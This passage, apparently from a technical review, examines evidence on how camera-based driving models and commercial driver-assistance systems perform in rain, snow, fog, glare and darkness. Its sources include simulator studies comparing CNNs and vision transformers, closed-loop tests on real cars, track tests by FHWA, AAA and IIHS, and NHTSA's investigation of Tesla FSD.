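Mallak and Maalouf (February 2026) used this approach in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* to compare a CNN with a ViT. They described each driving condition by five factors: scene (rural or urban), season, weather (dry, rain or snow), time (day or night), and the other agents on the road (cars or animals). They trained their main policies on 14 recordings of a rural road on dry summer days with other cars. They then tested the policies in those conditions and in 15 others. Five of the 15 differed from the training conditions in one factor, seven in two factors, and three in three factors.

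Some policies received a single frame and others the last 16. Three more policies passed frozen features from a foundation model (DINO, CLIP or BLIP-2, which links images with text) to a small ViT. The table gives the average success rate in per cent. Mallak and Maalouf do not report how the DINO and CLIP policies performed in the training conditions.

| Policy | Training conditions | One change | Two changes | Three changes | Average of the 15 |
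|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 100 | 40.9 | 40.7 | 39.2 | 40.4 |
| ViT | 100 | 63.3 | 56.3 | 49.4 | 57.2 |
| Recurrent CNN, 16 frames | 59.0 | 54.0 | 45.3 | 39.4 | 47.0 |
| ViT, 16 frames | 61.0 | 60.5 | 46.3 | 36.9 | 49.2 |
| DINO features and ViT | – | 86.2 | 81.9 | 85.3 | 84.0 |
| CLIP features and ViT | – | 86.9 | 84.8 | 89.2 | 86.4 |
| BLIP-2 features and ViT | 100 | 89.0 | 87.6 | 89.8 | 88.5 |

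The ViT beat the CNN by 16.8 points on average, though its lead shrank from 22 points after one change to 10 after three. The ViT took about 17 milliseconds per frame, 2.4 times as long as the CNN. Pretrained features raised the average by a further 27 to 31 points but took even longer. BLIP-2 took almost 2.4 seconds per frame. A car at 50 km/h travels 33 m in that time, so the simulator presumably waited for each command.

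On average, the policies' success rate fell by 31% when the road changed from rural to urban and by 31% when day changed to night. It fell by 10% when animals replaced cars and by 7% in rain.

Night and rain were about equally harmful to policies with BLIP-2 features, so the small figure for rain does not show that rain is much easier than darkness. All the rain tests took place in the city, so policies trained only on rural roads faced at least one other change along with the rain. The 7% appears to come from a single policy with BLIP-2 features, which had also trained on urban roads and scored 93.1% in urban rain. Another policy with these features, trained only on rural roads in daytime, scored 92.1% on the rural road at night. The overall figure for night also includes the policies without pretrained features, which did much worse.

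### Why one change in VISTA is more than one change

VISTA builds its images from real recordings. At each step it calculates where the policy's commands have taken the car and finds the frame recorded closest to that position. It then projects the frame into a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene and redraws it from the car's new viewpoint. Night and snow look realistic because a camera recorded them on a real road. But VISTA does not turn a summer recording into a winter one, so each season, time of day and type of weather needs its own drive. A test that changes one of these factors therefore also changes the recording.

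The choice of recording seems to have had a large effect. The policy with BLIP-2 features scored 60.6% in the city on a dry summer day, but 80.7% in the rain and 84.8% at night. In *Drive Anywhere*, Wang, Maalouf and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in the same simulator with a CNN, which scored 55% in the city on a dry day and 69% in the rain. Rain is unlikely to have made the driving easier, so the dry daytime city drives were probably harder for some other reason, perhaps the layout of the road. The 31% drop between rural and urban roads could depend heavily on those few drives.

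### How strong the evidence for the ViT is

Each episode lasted 200 steps at 30 frames per second, or 6.7 seconds. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 93 m in that time, which is enough to reveal a policy that quickly leaves its lane but not one that drifts slowly or fails at the next junction.

Mallak and Maalouf ran 100 episodes per condition. If each episode is a pass or a fail, a success rate of 50% has a 95% margin of error of

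1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.098,

or about 10 percentage points. A score such as 60.6% cannot come from 100 passes and fails, so the published figures are probably either the average share of each episode completed or averages over several runs. For a share completed, the margin would be at most the same size. It would be larger if many episodes came from the same few drives and so were not independent.

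Chance in the choice of episodes can't explain the gap between the CNN and the ViT, because an average over 15 conditions with 100 episodes each has a margin of error of only about 2.5 points. But there is no estimate of how much the averages would vary if the same models were retrained.

The two models may also have differed in ways other than their use of attention. Mallak and Maalouf describe them as the same size but do not give the number of weights, and the ViT's longer running time suggests that it did more computation. Their CNN used global pooling, which averages the features over all positions in the image. This is common in image classifiers, but a steering policy needs to know where the lane is, and pooling could discard much of that information. Mallak and Maalouf also used the same learning rate for all the models in a comparison, which may have suited one architecture better.

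An earlier study from an overlapping team, *See Less, Drive Better* (Mallak, Aasi and colleagues, January 2026), makes a weak CNN the more likely explanation. It used the same simulator and 14 of the same 15 kinds of test condition. Its CNN without foundation-model features averaged 55%, close to the later ViT's 57.2%, and its transformer versions performed similarly. Episode length does not explain why the earlier CNN did better than the later one. The earlier episodes were about three times as long, and a car that leaves its lane after a given number of seconds completes a smaller share of a longer episode.

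The evidence for pretrained features is stronger. They helped in both studies, and the open-loop planners that Wang, Zhou and colleagues built on a frozen DINOv3 backbone also lost very little performance under changes of style. In the tests by Wang, Maalouf and colleagues, the CNN without such features scored 14% in winter snow and 30% on a rural road at night, while a policy with BLIP-2 features scored 96% and 89%. But all the pretrained features came from transformers and were fed into a ViT. No CNN had comparable pretraining, so these experiments do not show whether a pretrained CNN would have done as well.

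*See Less, Drive Better* also identifies a possible drawback of attention. Because attention mixes information from all the patches, their features overlap heavily. In BLIP-2's features, 17 of 64 independent directions accounted for 90% of the variance. A policy can then learn coincidental patterns that repeat across many patches. When Mallak, Aasi and colleagues randomly removed half the patches from every frame, average success in unfamiliar conditions rose from 84% to 90%, and the policy ran 2.4 times as fast.

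### Combinations of changes

Mallak and Maalouf report that two changes together can do less harm than expected. On average, an urban scene lowered the success rate by 31.2% and night lowered it by 31.0%. If the effects were independent, both together would lower it by about 52% (1 − 0.69 × 0.69). The measured loss was 28.6%, less than for either change alone.

They suggest that street lighting at night makes important edges visible again. This fits the results of the CNN in *Drive Anywhere*, which scored 45% in the city at night and 30% on the unlit or poorly lit rural road. Street lighting does not explain why the policy with BLIP-2 features did better in the city by night than by day. Unusually difficult daytime city drives would explain that difference.

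Other combinations seemed to do more harm than expected. Moving from summer to spring lowered success by 15.2%, and moving from day to night lowered it by 31.0%. If these effects were independent, together they would lower success by about 42%. Moving from spring to summer and from day to night together lowered it by 81.0%.

But the 81.0% applies to policies trained in spring, and the only such policy that Mallak and Maalouf describe is a ViT trained on five recordings without pretrained features. The losses for single changes include results from much stronger policies, and the seasonal loss is for a change in the opposite direction. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the damage came from combining the changes. A proper test would give one policy's results for the new season alone, for night alone and for both together.

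Changing more factors made driving slightly harder for the policy with BLIP-2 features. Leaving out the difficult dry city day, its average success rate was 96.1% after one change, 91.6% after two and 89.8% after three. That day appears only among the conditions with one or two changes. Including it lowers those averages to 89.0% and 87.6%, which makes success appear to recover after three changes.

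### Training data and earlier frames

Mallak and Maalouf also trained a ViT on five recordings from different seasons. Its average success in unfamiliar conditions was 52.4% after training in summer, 50.9% after training in winter snow and 45.4% after training in spring. They conclude that winter training gives the best protection against a single change, because the winter policy scored 98% in such tests. But only one of the conditions they list differs from winter training in a single factor, and that condition is a similar snowy daytime drive with an animal instead of a car. The 98% is therefore weak evidence of how a policy trained in snow copes with a change of weather or light.

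More recordings probably helped less than the study's summary suggests. It reports a gain of 11.8 points from using 14 recordings instead of 5, but the 5 were from spring and the 14 from summer. Between the two summer sets, the gain was 4.8 points, from 52.4% to 57.2%. One policy with a single autumn recording reached 51.5%, so the content of the recordings can matter as much as their number.

Adding different conditions to the training data had clearer benefits. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of the policy with BLIP-2 features as Mallak and Maalouf added rural nights and then urban days.

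| Test condition | Rural day only | With rural night | With rural night and urban day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural, summer, dry, day | 100.0 | 98.3 | 98.9 |
| Urban, summer, dry, day | 60.6 | 70.1 | now in training |
| Urban, summer, rain, day | 80.7 | 78.7 | 93.1 |
| Rural, winter, snow, day | 99.1 | 99.4 | 94.1 |

Urban training, which included no rain, improved driving in urban rain by more than 12 points. Night training appeared to improve urban daytime driving by 9.5 points, but this gain is less certain. If the results were passes and fails from 100 independent episodes, its margin of error would be about 13 points.

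The results for the policies given 16 frames do not show whether earlier frames help. These policies succeeded only about 60% of the time in their own training conditions, where the single-frame policies scored 100%, so they had not learned the basic task well. The 16-frame ViT's success rate stayed almost the same after one change in conditions, but it had little room to drop because it started low, as DETR's score did on the ACDC images.

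### Weather tests in CARLA

The CARLA simulator draws every image from a model of a town, so a researcher can change only the weather and keep the road the same. In the first standard tests, from 2017, researchers trained a policy in one small town under four kinds of weather, then tested it there in two new kinds of weather, in a second town, and in the second town under the new weather. *Multi-task Learning with Attention for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Ishihara, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2021) gives success rates for the hardest task, following a route through traffic.

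| Policy | Training conditions | New weather | New town | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CILRS | 95% | 70% | 70% | 67% |
| MT | 99% | 99% | 78% | 86% |
| Their policy without attention | 96% | 96% | 82% | 88% |
| Their policy with attention | 99% | 97% | 91% | 91% |

New weather hardly affected three of the four policies, but the new town lowered every score. The weather test was mild, since the training data already included heavy rain at noon and a clear sunset. CILRS lost about as much from both changes together as from either one alone. The recordings cannot explain this, so combined changes may really do less harm than expected. However, CILRS's success in the new town varied widely between training runs.

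Adding attention raised success by 9 points in the new town but by only 1 point in new weather. The attention was a small module that strengthens some features of a ResNet-34 and weakens others, not self-attention, so the result can't be used to judge transformer backbones.

Many later studies followed the same pattern. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes policies trained in clear or cloudy weather and tested in heavy rain or at sunset.

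Larger changes in simulated weather can make a CNN fail often. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) describes closed-loop tests of DAVE-2, the steering system built around PilotNet, on 15 simulated roads. Its success rate was 14% in fog, 35% in snow, 42% in rain and 21% by moonlight. After fine-tuning, the success rate rose to 57% in fog and 78% in the other three conditions. The roads stayed the same, so the comparison isolates weather and light better than the VISTA tests do. But with only 15 roads, each one accounts for about 7 percentage points of the success rate, and the study included no transformer.

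Dense fog also hides information. *Adding Thermal Awareness to Visual Systems in Real-Time via Distilled Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that CILRS drove more safely in CARLA's heavy fog and night glare when software added thermal-camera information to its images. It did so in both a town from its training data and an unfamiliar one. The policy's weights did not change, so the improvement came from the input, though the processed images may also have helped by looking more like the training images.

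### Fail2Drive and failures beyond perception

Recent CARLA tests focus on unfamiliar objects and situations. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) uses 100 pairs of short routes, with the same road and planned traffic in each pair. One route contains a situation familiar from standard CARLA training, and the other contains an altered version, such as an animal crossing the road instead of a pedestrian. Across seven driving models, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8% on the altered routes.

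None of the 17 types of change alters the weather or light. The closest test covered stop signs with stickers, snow and other materials. Three of the four strongest models stopped as reliably as they did with uncovered signs. The fourth, SimLingo, violated stop signs in 33% of cases, up from 6%, mostly because it stopped too far from the line.

*Fail2Drive* shows that better perception would not prevent every failure in unfamiliar conditions. PlanT 2.0 needs no camera because the simulator gives it the true positions of all objects, yet its success rate fell by 31.8%, more than any other model's. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the traffic cones from a construction site but left the large warning sign in the road, PlanT 2.0's score dropped from 100 to 0. It had apparently learned to change lanes for cones rather than for anything that blocked its path. Similarly, a planner trained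 only on clear roads might drive too fast in fog even if its backbone detects everything visible.

Pretraining did not prevent such failures either. SimLingo is built on a pretrained vision-language model, but its success rate fell by 30.6%, compared with 19.7% for TCP, an older CNN-based policy. This is not a fair comparison of backbones, because the two models also differ in training and design, and TCP succeeded on only 39% of the familiar routes, compared with 79% for SimLingo. Still, SimLingo's decline suggests that the large benefit of pretrained features in VISTA, where the task was to stay in lane and avoid obstacles, may not extend to situations that call for a new decision.

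### What simulated images leave out

CARLA's images are less detailed than photographs, and Shapiro and colleagues note that until recently it used an older graphics engine with limited realism. The names of its weather settings can also be misleading. In Shapiro and colleagues' images, "night" had a fog density of 5 to 15 while "clear" had almost no fog, so a drop in a model's performance from "clear" to "night" would not measure the effect of darkness alone.

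A detector that does well on simulated images can do poorly on real ones. Yu and colleagues copied 15 Beijing intersections into the CARLA simulator and matched the simulated cameras to those of nuScenes. BEVFormer trained on the simulated images scored 0.632 for vehicles when tested on simulated images, but only 0.129 on real nuScenes images. A version trained on nuScenes scored 0.591 on the real images. Yu and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in the camera data, such as image processing and compression. Their simulated drives include rain and fog, but they do not report results by weather.

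VISTA avoids much of this problem by using real photographs, but it has other limits in bad weather. A raindrop on the windscreen moves with the car, and lens flare changes with the camera's direction. Because VISTA projects the whole recorded frame into the scene, it would presumably move both as if they were part of the road. Its recordings also come from drives that a person could complete, so they are unlikely to include fog or rain too dense to drive in.

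VISTA also simplifies the car's movement, calculating it from steering and speed with a kinematic model, which leaves out the forces on the tyres. A policy can therefore score 96% in snow without having to brake or turn on a slippery surface. Tests with a physical car include the effects of grip and of water on the glass. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), for example, reports such tests with mud, raindrops and wet roads.

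## Controlled tests on real vehicles

Engineers can drive a real car over the same stretch of track with and without rain. If the car brakes with no obstacle ahead, and does so only in the rain, the rain is the likely cause. But every run takes time and money, so many of the results below come from only three to seven runs.

### Degraded images fed to a moving car

The most detailed study of a camera model is *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, by Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco of the Technical University of Munich (July 2026). Their Volkswagen Passat steered itself along a public street at 20 km/h, using a small CNN modelled on DAVE-2 and trained on 150 drives along the same street. The street has curves, no lane markings, and cars parked partly in the lane. A computer in the car altered each camera frame before the network received it, so the test was closed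 loop.

The team first measured how 41 kinds of image degradation changed the steering commands on a recorded drive of 3,840 frames. For each frame, they squared the difference between the commands for the degraded and original images, then averaged the results. The angles are in radians at the steering wheel, so an average of 0.10 corresponds to a typical error of √0.10 = 0.32 radians, or 18 degrees.

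In the street tests, each degradation started at the strongest of five levels and was reduced until the car could finish the route. The errors in the table are averages over the five levels.

| Degradation | Recorded error | Strongest level at which the car finished | Result at level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 2.66 | 1 | Steered too wildly to start |
| Sun glare | 1.27 | 2 | Turned too little in a bend |
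| Frost | 1.11 | 1 | Collision |
| Raindrops | 0.80 | 5 | Finished |
| Darkening | 0.56 | 4 | Turned too little in a bend |
| Image compression | 0.35 | 2 | Turned too sharply |
| Snow | 0.21 | 5 | Finished |
| High-pass filter | 0.10 | 4 | Collision |

Recorded error poorly predicted how the car drove. Raindrops produced eight times the error of the high-pass filter, which keeps edges and fine texture but removes broad differences in brightness. Yet the car completed the route under the strongest raindrop setting, while under the strongest filter setting it collided after 96% of the route. Artificial glare was harmful by both measures. It changed steering commands by up to just over a full turn of the wheel, and at its three strongest levels the car failed about halfway along the route.

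Averaging the error over recorded frames gives an eighteen-degree error the same weight on an empty stretch of road as beside a parked car. Errors that alternate between left and right also count as much as errors that always pull the same way, although alternating errors partly cancel out as the car moves.

Chance may account for some of the mismatch. The car seems to have made only one run at each level, and the high-pass filter's error on recorded data was about the same at all five, so luck could explain why the car finished at level 4 but collided at level 5. Across all the degradations, the rank correlation between error on recorded data and failure on the street was 0.56, where 1 would mean the same order on both measures. Lambertenghi and colleagues also report that none of the five worst cases on recorded data were among the five worst on the street. The lack of overlap is weaker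 evidence of a mismatch than it seems, because a single run can only pass or fail, so many cases must have tied for worst.

The street tests also left out fog and falling rain. The software needed about 288 milliseconds to add fog to a frame and 40 to add rain, but the camera delivered a new frame every 33 milliseconds.

A separate lidar system in the same car grouped laser points into objects by their geometry. In the runs it completed, it detected at least 94% of the vehicles within 5 m. But it sometimes lost a vehicle briefly before detecting it again, and the team suspects that such gaps caused some of the collisions in other runs. This is the flicker problem described earlier, which barely affects the average detection rate.

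### Real glare, mud and rain

In the same study, the team then tested whether training on artificially degraded images helps in real conditions. They added one randomly degraded copy of every training image and fine-tuned the CNN on the enlarged set. They drove the original and fine-tuned versions alternately over the full 450 m route, three times in each condition.

| Condition | Original CNN finished | Fine-tuned CNN finished | Where the original's failed runs ended |
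|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | – |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 42% and 62% of the route |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 43% to 60% |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 35% to 61% |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 13%, 14% and 67% |

The plan also included heavy cloud, but the results contain no runs for it.

In the four difficult conditions, the original network finished one of 12 runs and the fine-tuned network finished all 12. All three of the original network's runs into the sun ended in collisions. The images must have contained the needed information, at least for this street, because the same network could use it after further training. The artificial degradations did not have to look realistic to help, which agrees with the benefit of synthetic corruptions in the RoboBEV tests.

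The original network finished its route with the strongest artificial raindrops but failed in all three runs with real ones. The two tests used different routes, and the longer one may have been more difficult, but the result is still a reason not to treat success with artificial rain as proof that a car can cope with real rain.

Twelve successes still leave room for a fairly high failure rate. If a car passes n independent runs without a failure, the highest failure rate compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

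1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 12 runs this is 22%, and for the three runs in any one condition it is 63%. The improvement over the original network is far too large to be luck, but the fine-tuned network's true reliability is still uncertain. The team also trained the network in autumn and tested it in winter on the same street, so it may have learned that street's particular bends. The benefit could be smaller on an unfamiliar street.

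The camera model in this study was a small CNN of a 2016 design, so its failures are not evidence about modern CNNs. The driving tests included no attention-based model, so they cannot show whether a transformer would have needed the extra training.

### Rain on a closed track

Tests of cars on sale evaluate complete commercial systems rather than a single known network. *Automated Vehicles and Adverse Weather* (Neumeister and Pape, 2019), a report for the US Federal Highway Administration, describes tests of five Level 2 cars on a closed track in Ohio. All five had cameras and four also had radar. Vehicles A, B and C generally made three runs per condition in March 2018, and D and E usually made up to seven in early 2019. The report doesn't say which car had only cameras, but the results show that it was Vehicle B.

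In one test, the cars followed another vehicle at 20 or 30 mph (32 or 48 km/h) through 300 m of artificial rain. Vehicle B braked hard in all six runs as it approached the sprinklers, as though it had detected an obstacle. The two camera-and-radar cars, Vehicles A and C, tended to lose track of the vehicle ahead briefly and speed up, A by about 3 km/h and C by almost 8 km/h, before detecting it again.

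Another test imitated a traffic jam, with the vehicle ahead stopping and starting at low speed. The table gives the range of each car's smallest gap over its runs.

| Car | Dry | Rain | Partly iced sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, camera and radar | 4.9–5.5 m | 6.1–7.8 m | 1.9–3.8 m |
| B, camera only | 1.9–2.3 m | 0.3–1.8 m | Did not work |
| C, camera and radar | 4.2–4.3 m | 5.6–6.3 m | 1.1–1.5 m |

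In rain, the cars with radar left more room than on a dry road. Vehicle B left less, and the test driver had to brake in two of its three runs. It was also the only one of the three cars whose lane-departure warnings got worse in the rain, with no warning in one of three runs.

Neumeister and Pape conclude that bad weather impaired the camera-only system most, and the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Field Test of Automated Vehicles in Adverse Weather* (2022) repeats this in its headline. This is plausible because rain obstructs radar less than it obstructs a camera, but the tests included only one camera-only car, Vehicle B, with three runs per condition. Vehicle B was also the weakest of the three cars in the dry, where it kept the smallest gap and switched itself off before the end of every traffic-jam run. Its poor results in rain could come from its software as much as from its lack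 of radar.

### Ice, snow and low sun

Ice affected radar as well as cameras. A layer about 6 mm thick over the sensors disabled the systems on every car tested. The engineers scraped it away until the systems would switch on again. Vehicle A ran with a clear camera and thin ice over its radar, and Vehicle C with a clear radar and thin ice in front of its camera. Both followed much more closely than in dry conditions, as the last column of the table shows. This is arguably more dangerous than a complete shutdown, because the driver has less reason to take over. In natural snowfall, Vehicle C's cruise control would not start and displayed a message about reduced radar visibility.

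Snow on the road sometimes made the lane easier for a car to find. At 45 miles an hour (72 km/h), Vehicle D indicated that it recognised the lane lines in none of its dry runs but in four of seven runs with snow spread over the markings. Neumeister and Pape suggest that the edge of the snow stood out from the asphalt more clearly than the paint did. Vehicle D still crossed the line in every one of those runs, including those in which it recognised the markings. Vehicle E, which had a more capable system, stayed in its lane in all seven dry runs and in six of seven with the markings covered.

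In later tests for the same agency, a camera-based car followed a ridge of piled-up snow into the next lane, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Automated Vehicles and Adverse Weather* fact sheet. A snow edge is a useful guide only if it follows the lane. A detector that picks up a strong edge instead of the hidden lane line may give the driver no sign of the error.

The engineers drove the test cars round a bend facing a sun less than 15 degrees above the horizon. Glare had little effect on the cars that could handle the bend without it. Vehicle C kept its lane in all three runs and Vehicle E in all seven. Vehicle D left its lane in six of seven runs, but it did the same without glare, so those failures can't be attributed to the sun. The Munich network's collisions in glare therefore show how that network failed and can't be generalised to all camera systems.

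*Automated Vehicles and Adverse Weather Phase 3*, by Boyapati, Eddy and Seitz, describes the later tests, held in 2020 and 2021 with a planned minimum of seven runs per scenario. In summer, two cars drove at 45 miles an hour past roadworks barrels, misleading brake marks and fading lane lines, on a dry road, on a wet road with sun glare, and on a wet road at night with glare from lights. No condition was consistently the hardest, and the effect of each depended on the car and the task.

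In winter, a camera-based Level 2 car did worse than a Level 3 prototype that relied on lidar and a detailed map of the track. The comparison does not directly measure what lidar adds, because the prototype could use its map to follow a programmed path without seeing the lane markings, and the camera-based car also had radar. The prototype sometimes lost its position on the map and wrongly calculated that it had strayed far from its path.

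### Emergency braking in rain

Two American organisations, AAA (a federation of motoring clubs) and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, funded by insurers), regularly test driver assistance in new cars. Both concentrate on automatic emergency braking, which should stop the car if the driver fails to react.

In AAA's *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021), engineers sprayed water onto the windscreens of moving cars. The cars hit a stopped vehicle in 17% of runs at 25 miles an hour (40 km/h) and 33% at 35 miles an hour (56 km/h). In a separate lane-keeping test, they crossed the lane marking in 69% of runs. A dirty windscreen caused no collisions.

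The water came from a nozzle mounted on the car, according to Automotive Testing Technology International. The air ahead would have stayed clear and the road mostly dry, so the test isolates the effect of water in front of the camera. Real rain could be worse, because it also obscures distant objects and lengthens the stopping distance. HowStuffWorks' *Car Safety Systems Don't Always 'See' in Bad Weather, AAA Says* reports that the test involved four common SUVs, too few to represent all the cars on sale at the time.

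Newer cars may do better. In a later AAA study, 2024 models avoided every forward collision at speeds up to 35 miles an hour, according to Automotive Fleet's *New Study Shows Automatic Emergency Braking Improves Crash Avoidance in 2024 Vehicles* (2024). But that study tested braking in general, which is no substitute for repeating the rain test with the same cars.

### Pedestrians at night

Pedestrian detection at night has improved considerably. In AAA's 2019 tests, none of the cars avoided an adult-sized dummy crossing the road in the dark. In IIHS's 2022 night test, more than half of 23 cars still failed to detect the dummy or slowed too late (Fortune, 2022). AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) repeated the 2019 night test at 25 miles an hour with recent versions of the same models: a Honda Accord, a Toyota Camry, a Chevrolet Malibu and a Tesla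 Model 3. The cars avoided the dummy in 60% of runs. Because AAA used the same procedure and models, the improvement probably reflects better systems, though it could come from changes to the cameras, other sensors, headlights or software.

The average hides large differences between cars. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes another test, in which researchers drove three 2023 models towards a crossing dummy in the dark at 25 miles an hour. They varied the dummy's clothing and the lighting at the crossing, up to the federally recommended 20 lux. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Subaru Forester hit it once. The table gives the average reduction in speed, with low-beam headlights unless stated otherwise.

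| Clothing and street lighting | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, none | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Black, none, high beams | 40% | 68% | 100% |
| Black, 20 lux | 39% | 84% | 100% |
| White, none | 0% | 38% | 100% |
| White, 10 lux | 95% | 33% | 100% |
| White, 20 lux | 62% | 32% | 100% |
| Black with reflective strips, any level | 0% | 0% | 82–100% |

High beams and street lighting helped the Honda and the Mazda detect the dummy in black, as expected if their cameras had lacked light. Reflective strips made detection worse. Neither car slowed at all for the dummy wearing them, even though the strips return more light to the car and their movement helps human drivers recognise a person. The cause looks like unfamiliar appearance rather than a lack of light, and better training might correct it. IIHS says only that the moving strips probably confused the systems.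 AAA also found that the effect of high-visibility clothing at night varied by car, from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

These night tests are easier than many real encounters. More than 80% of US pedestrian deaths from 2018 to 2022 occurred on roads with speed limits of at least 35 miles an hour (Streetsblog USA, 2025). At 35 miles an hour a car needs about twice as much room to brake as at 25, so it must recognise a pedestrian from farther away.

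### Rare failures and undisclosed networks

Track tests are good at exposing frequent failures but much less useful for proving that a car is safe. Three runs were enough to show that Vehicle B had trouble following traffic through artificial rain. By the formula above, however, Vehicle E's seven successes in glare are compatible with a failure rate of up to 35%. Showing that a car fails in fewer than one in 1,000 such encounters would take about 3,000 runs without a failure, for one manoeuvre in one kind of weather. No test described here included nearly that many runs, and none could cover the unusual combinations of conditions that drivers meet on public roads.

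The track tests also do not show whether attention-based models cope better. The published results do not identify the cars' neural networks, and two cars can differ in their cameras, radar, headlights, training data and confidence threshold for braking. Any of these differences could explain the Forester's success.

A direct test would train a CNN and an attention-based model on the same images, with similar pretraining, and alternate them in the same car under the same conditions. Lambertenghi and colleagues have already run such a test with two versions of one CNN. The main obstacle is the number of runs needed. If one network failed in 10% of runs and the other in 20%, detecting the difference reliably would take about 200 runs with each.

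## Crashes and investigations of systems in use

Cars on public roads cover far more distance than cars in track tests, so their crashes can reveal failures too rare to appear in three or seven test runs. One of the largest investigations of such failures concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone. Despite its name, FSD requires a driver to supervise it.

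### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

On 17 October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system, covering about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla with FSD engaged entered an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One crash killed a pedestrian and another injured someone.

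On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes this as the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. The opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, with the toll unchanged at one death and one injury. NHTSA also planned to analyse six more recent incidents that might be related. The 3.2 million vehicles include every Tesla in which anyone in the US has ever activated FSD, so the figure overstates how many cars use it regularly.

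NHTSA's question had also become narrower. In 2024, the agency asked whether FSD responded appropriately to poor visibility. By 2026, it was asking whether FSD detected that its cameras' view was poor and warned the driver in time. A driver-assistance system may leave a difficult situation to the driver only if the driver knows about it.

NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility covers only conditions that the car cannot clear, so the nine crashes are not a count of all FSD crashes in bad weather or at night. The agency notes that wipers may clear ordinary rain and headlights may overcome darkness. The investigation may therefore leave out many crashes in ordinary darkness, even though night lowered scores more than fog, rain or snow in the tests on real images.

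### Software that detects a degraded view

Tesla developed its degradation detection software in 2021, when it began removing radar from its cars. Even when fog completely hides a vehicle, the software may detect that the image has lost contrast and warn the driver.

Such software has to balance missed warnings against false ones. Suppose the view is badly degraded for one minute in every 1,000. A detector that catches 95% of the bad minutes and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones will give about 11 warnings per 1,000 minutes, only about one of them genuine. With a stricter threshold, it might wrongly flag 0.1% of the good minutes but catch only 70% of the bad ones. About 41% of the warnings would then be genuine.

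In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, with no warning or one that came too late. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. By the earlier calculation, a car at 100 km/h needs 77 m to stop on a dry road, a distance it covers in 2.8 seconds at that speed. If the warning came less than 2.8 seconds before the car would reach a stationary vehicle, even an attentive driver could not stop in time.

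These findings do not show whether the vehicles ahead were missing from the images or only hard to recognise. NHTSA has asked Tesla for video of the crashes, which could help answer this. If a person can pick out the vehicle in the video, better training might have allowed FSD to detect it. Otherwise, the car probably needed another sensor, a lower speed or an earlier warning.

Tesla reported the fatal crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began work on a software update the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. NHTSA's summaries do not explain why it would have made no difference to the other six. Even in those three, the effect might only have been an earlier warning, which prevents a crash only if the driver responds. When NHTSA upgraded the case in March 2026, it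 did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

There may also have been more than nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period. NHTSA had already opened a separate audit, described in its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), after finding that Tesla had submitted numerous crash reports several months or more after the crashes.

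### What NHTSA asked Tesla in July 2026

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July, includes a request for the greatest distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Anyone with those distances could calculate a car's maximum safe speed in each condition, as in the earlier stopping-distance examples.

Other requests concern the warnings. NHTSA asks how often the detection software was right and wrong, how many of its training examples showed fog, glare or dust, and whether Tesla changed it to reduce unnecessary braking. The agency also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. The change may make false alerts less annoying, but drivers may also be more likely to miss correct ones.

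NHTSA also asks whether Tesla's public statements match what FSD can do. When someone posted a video saying that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that it "can operate in all conditions". Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Based on the reports of the nine crashes, NHTSA says the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

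Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them, including the details of each crash, to 23 September. The investigation still appears to be open. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described it as under way in October. A Chinese article, 试驾备忘录's *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (2026), also treated it as open on 5 December, but is weaker evidence because an AI system wrote it from public information.

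### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar

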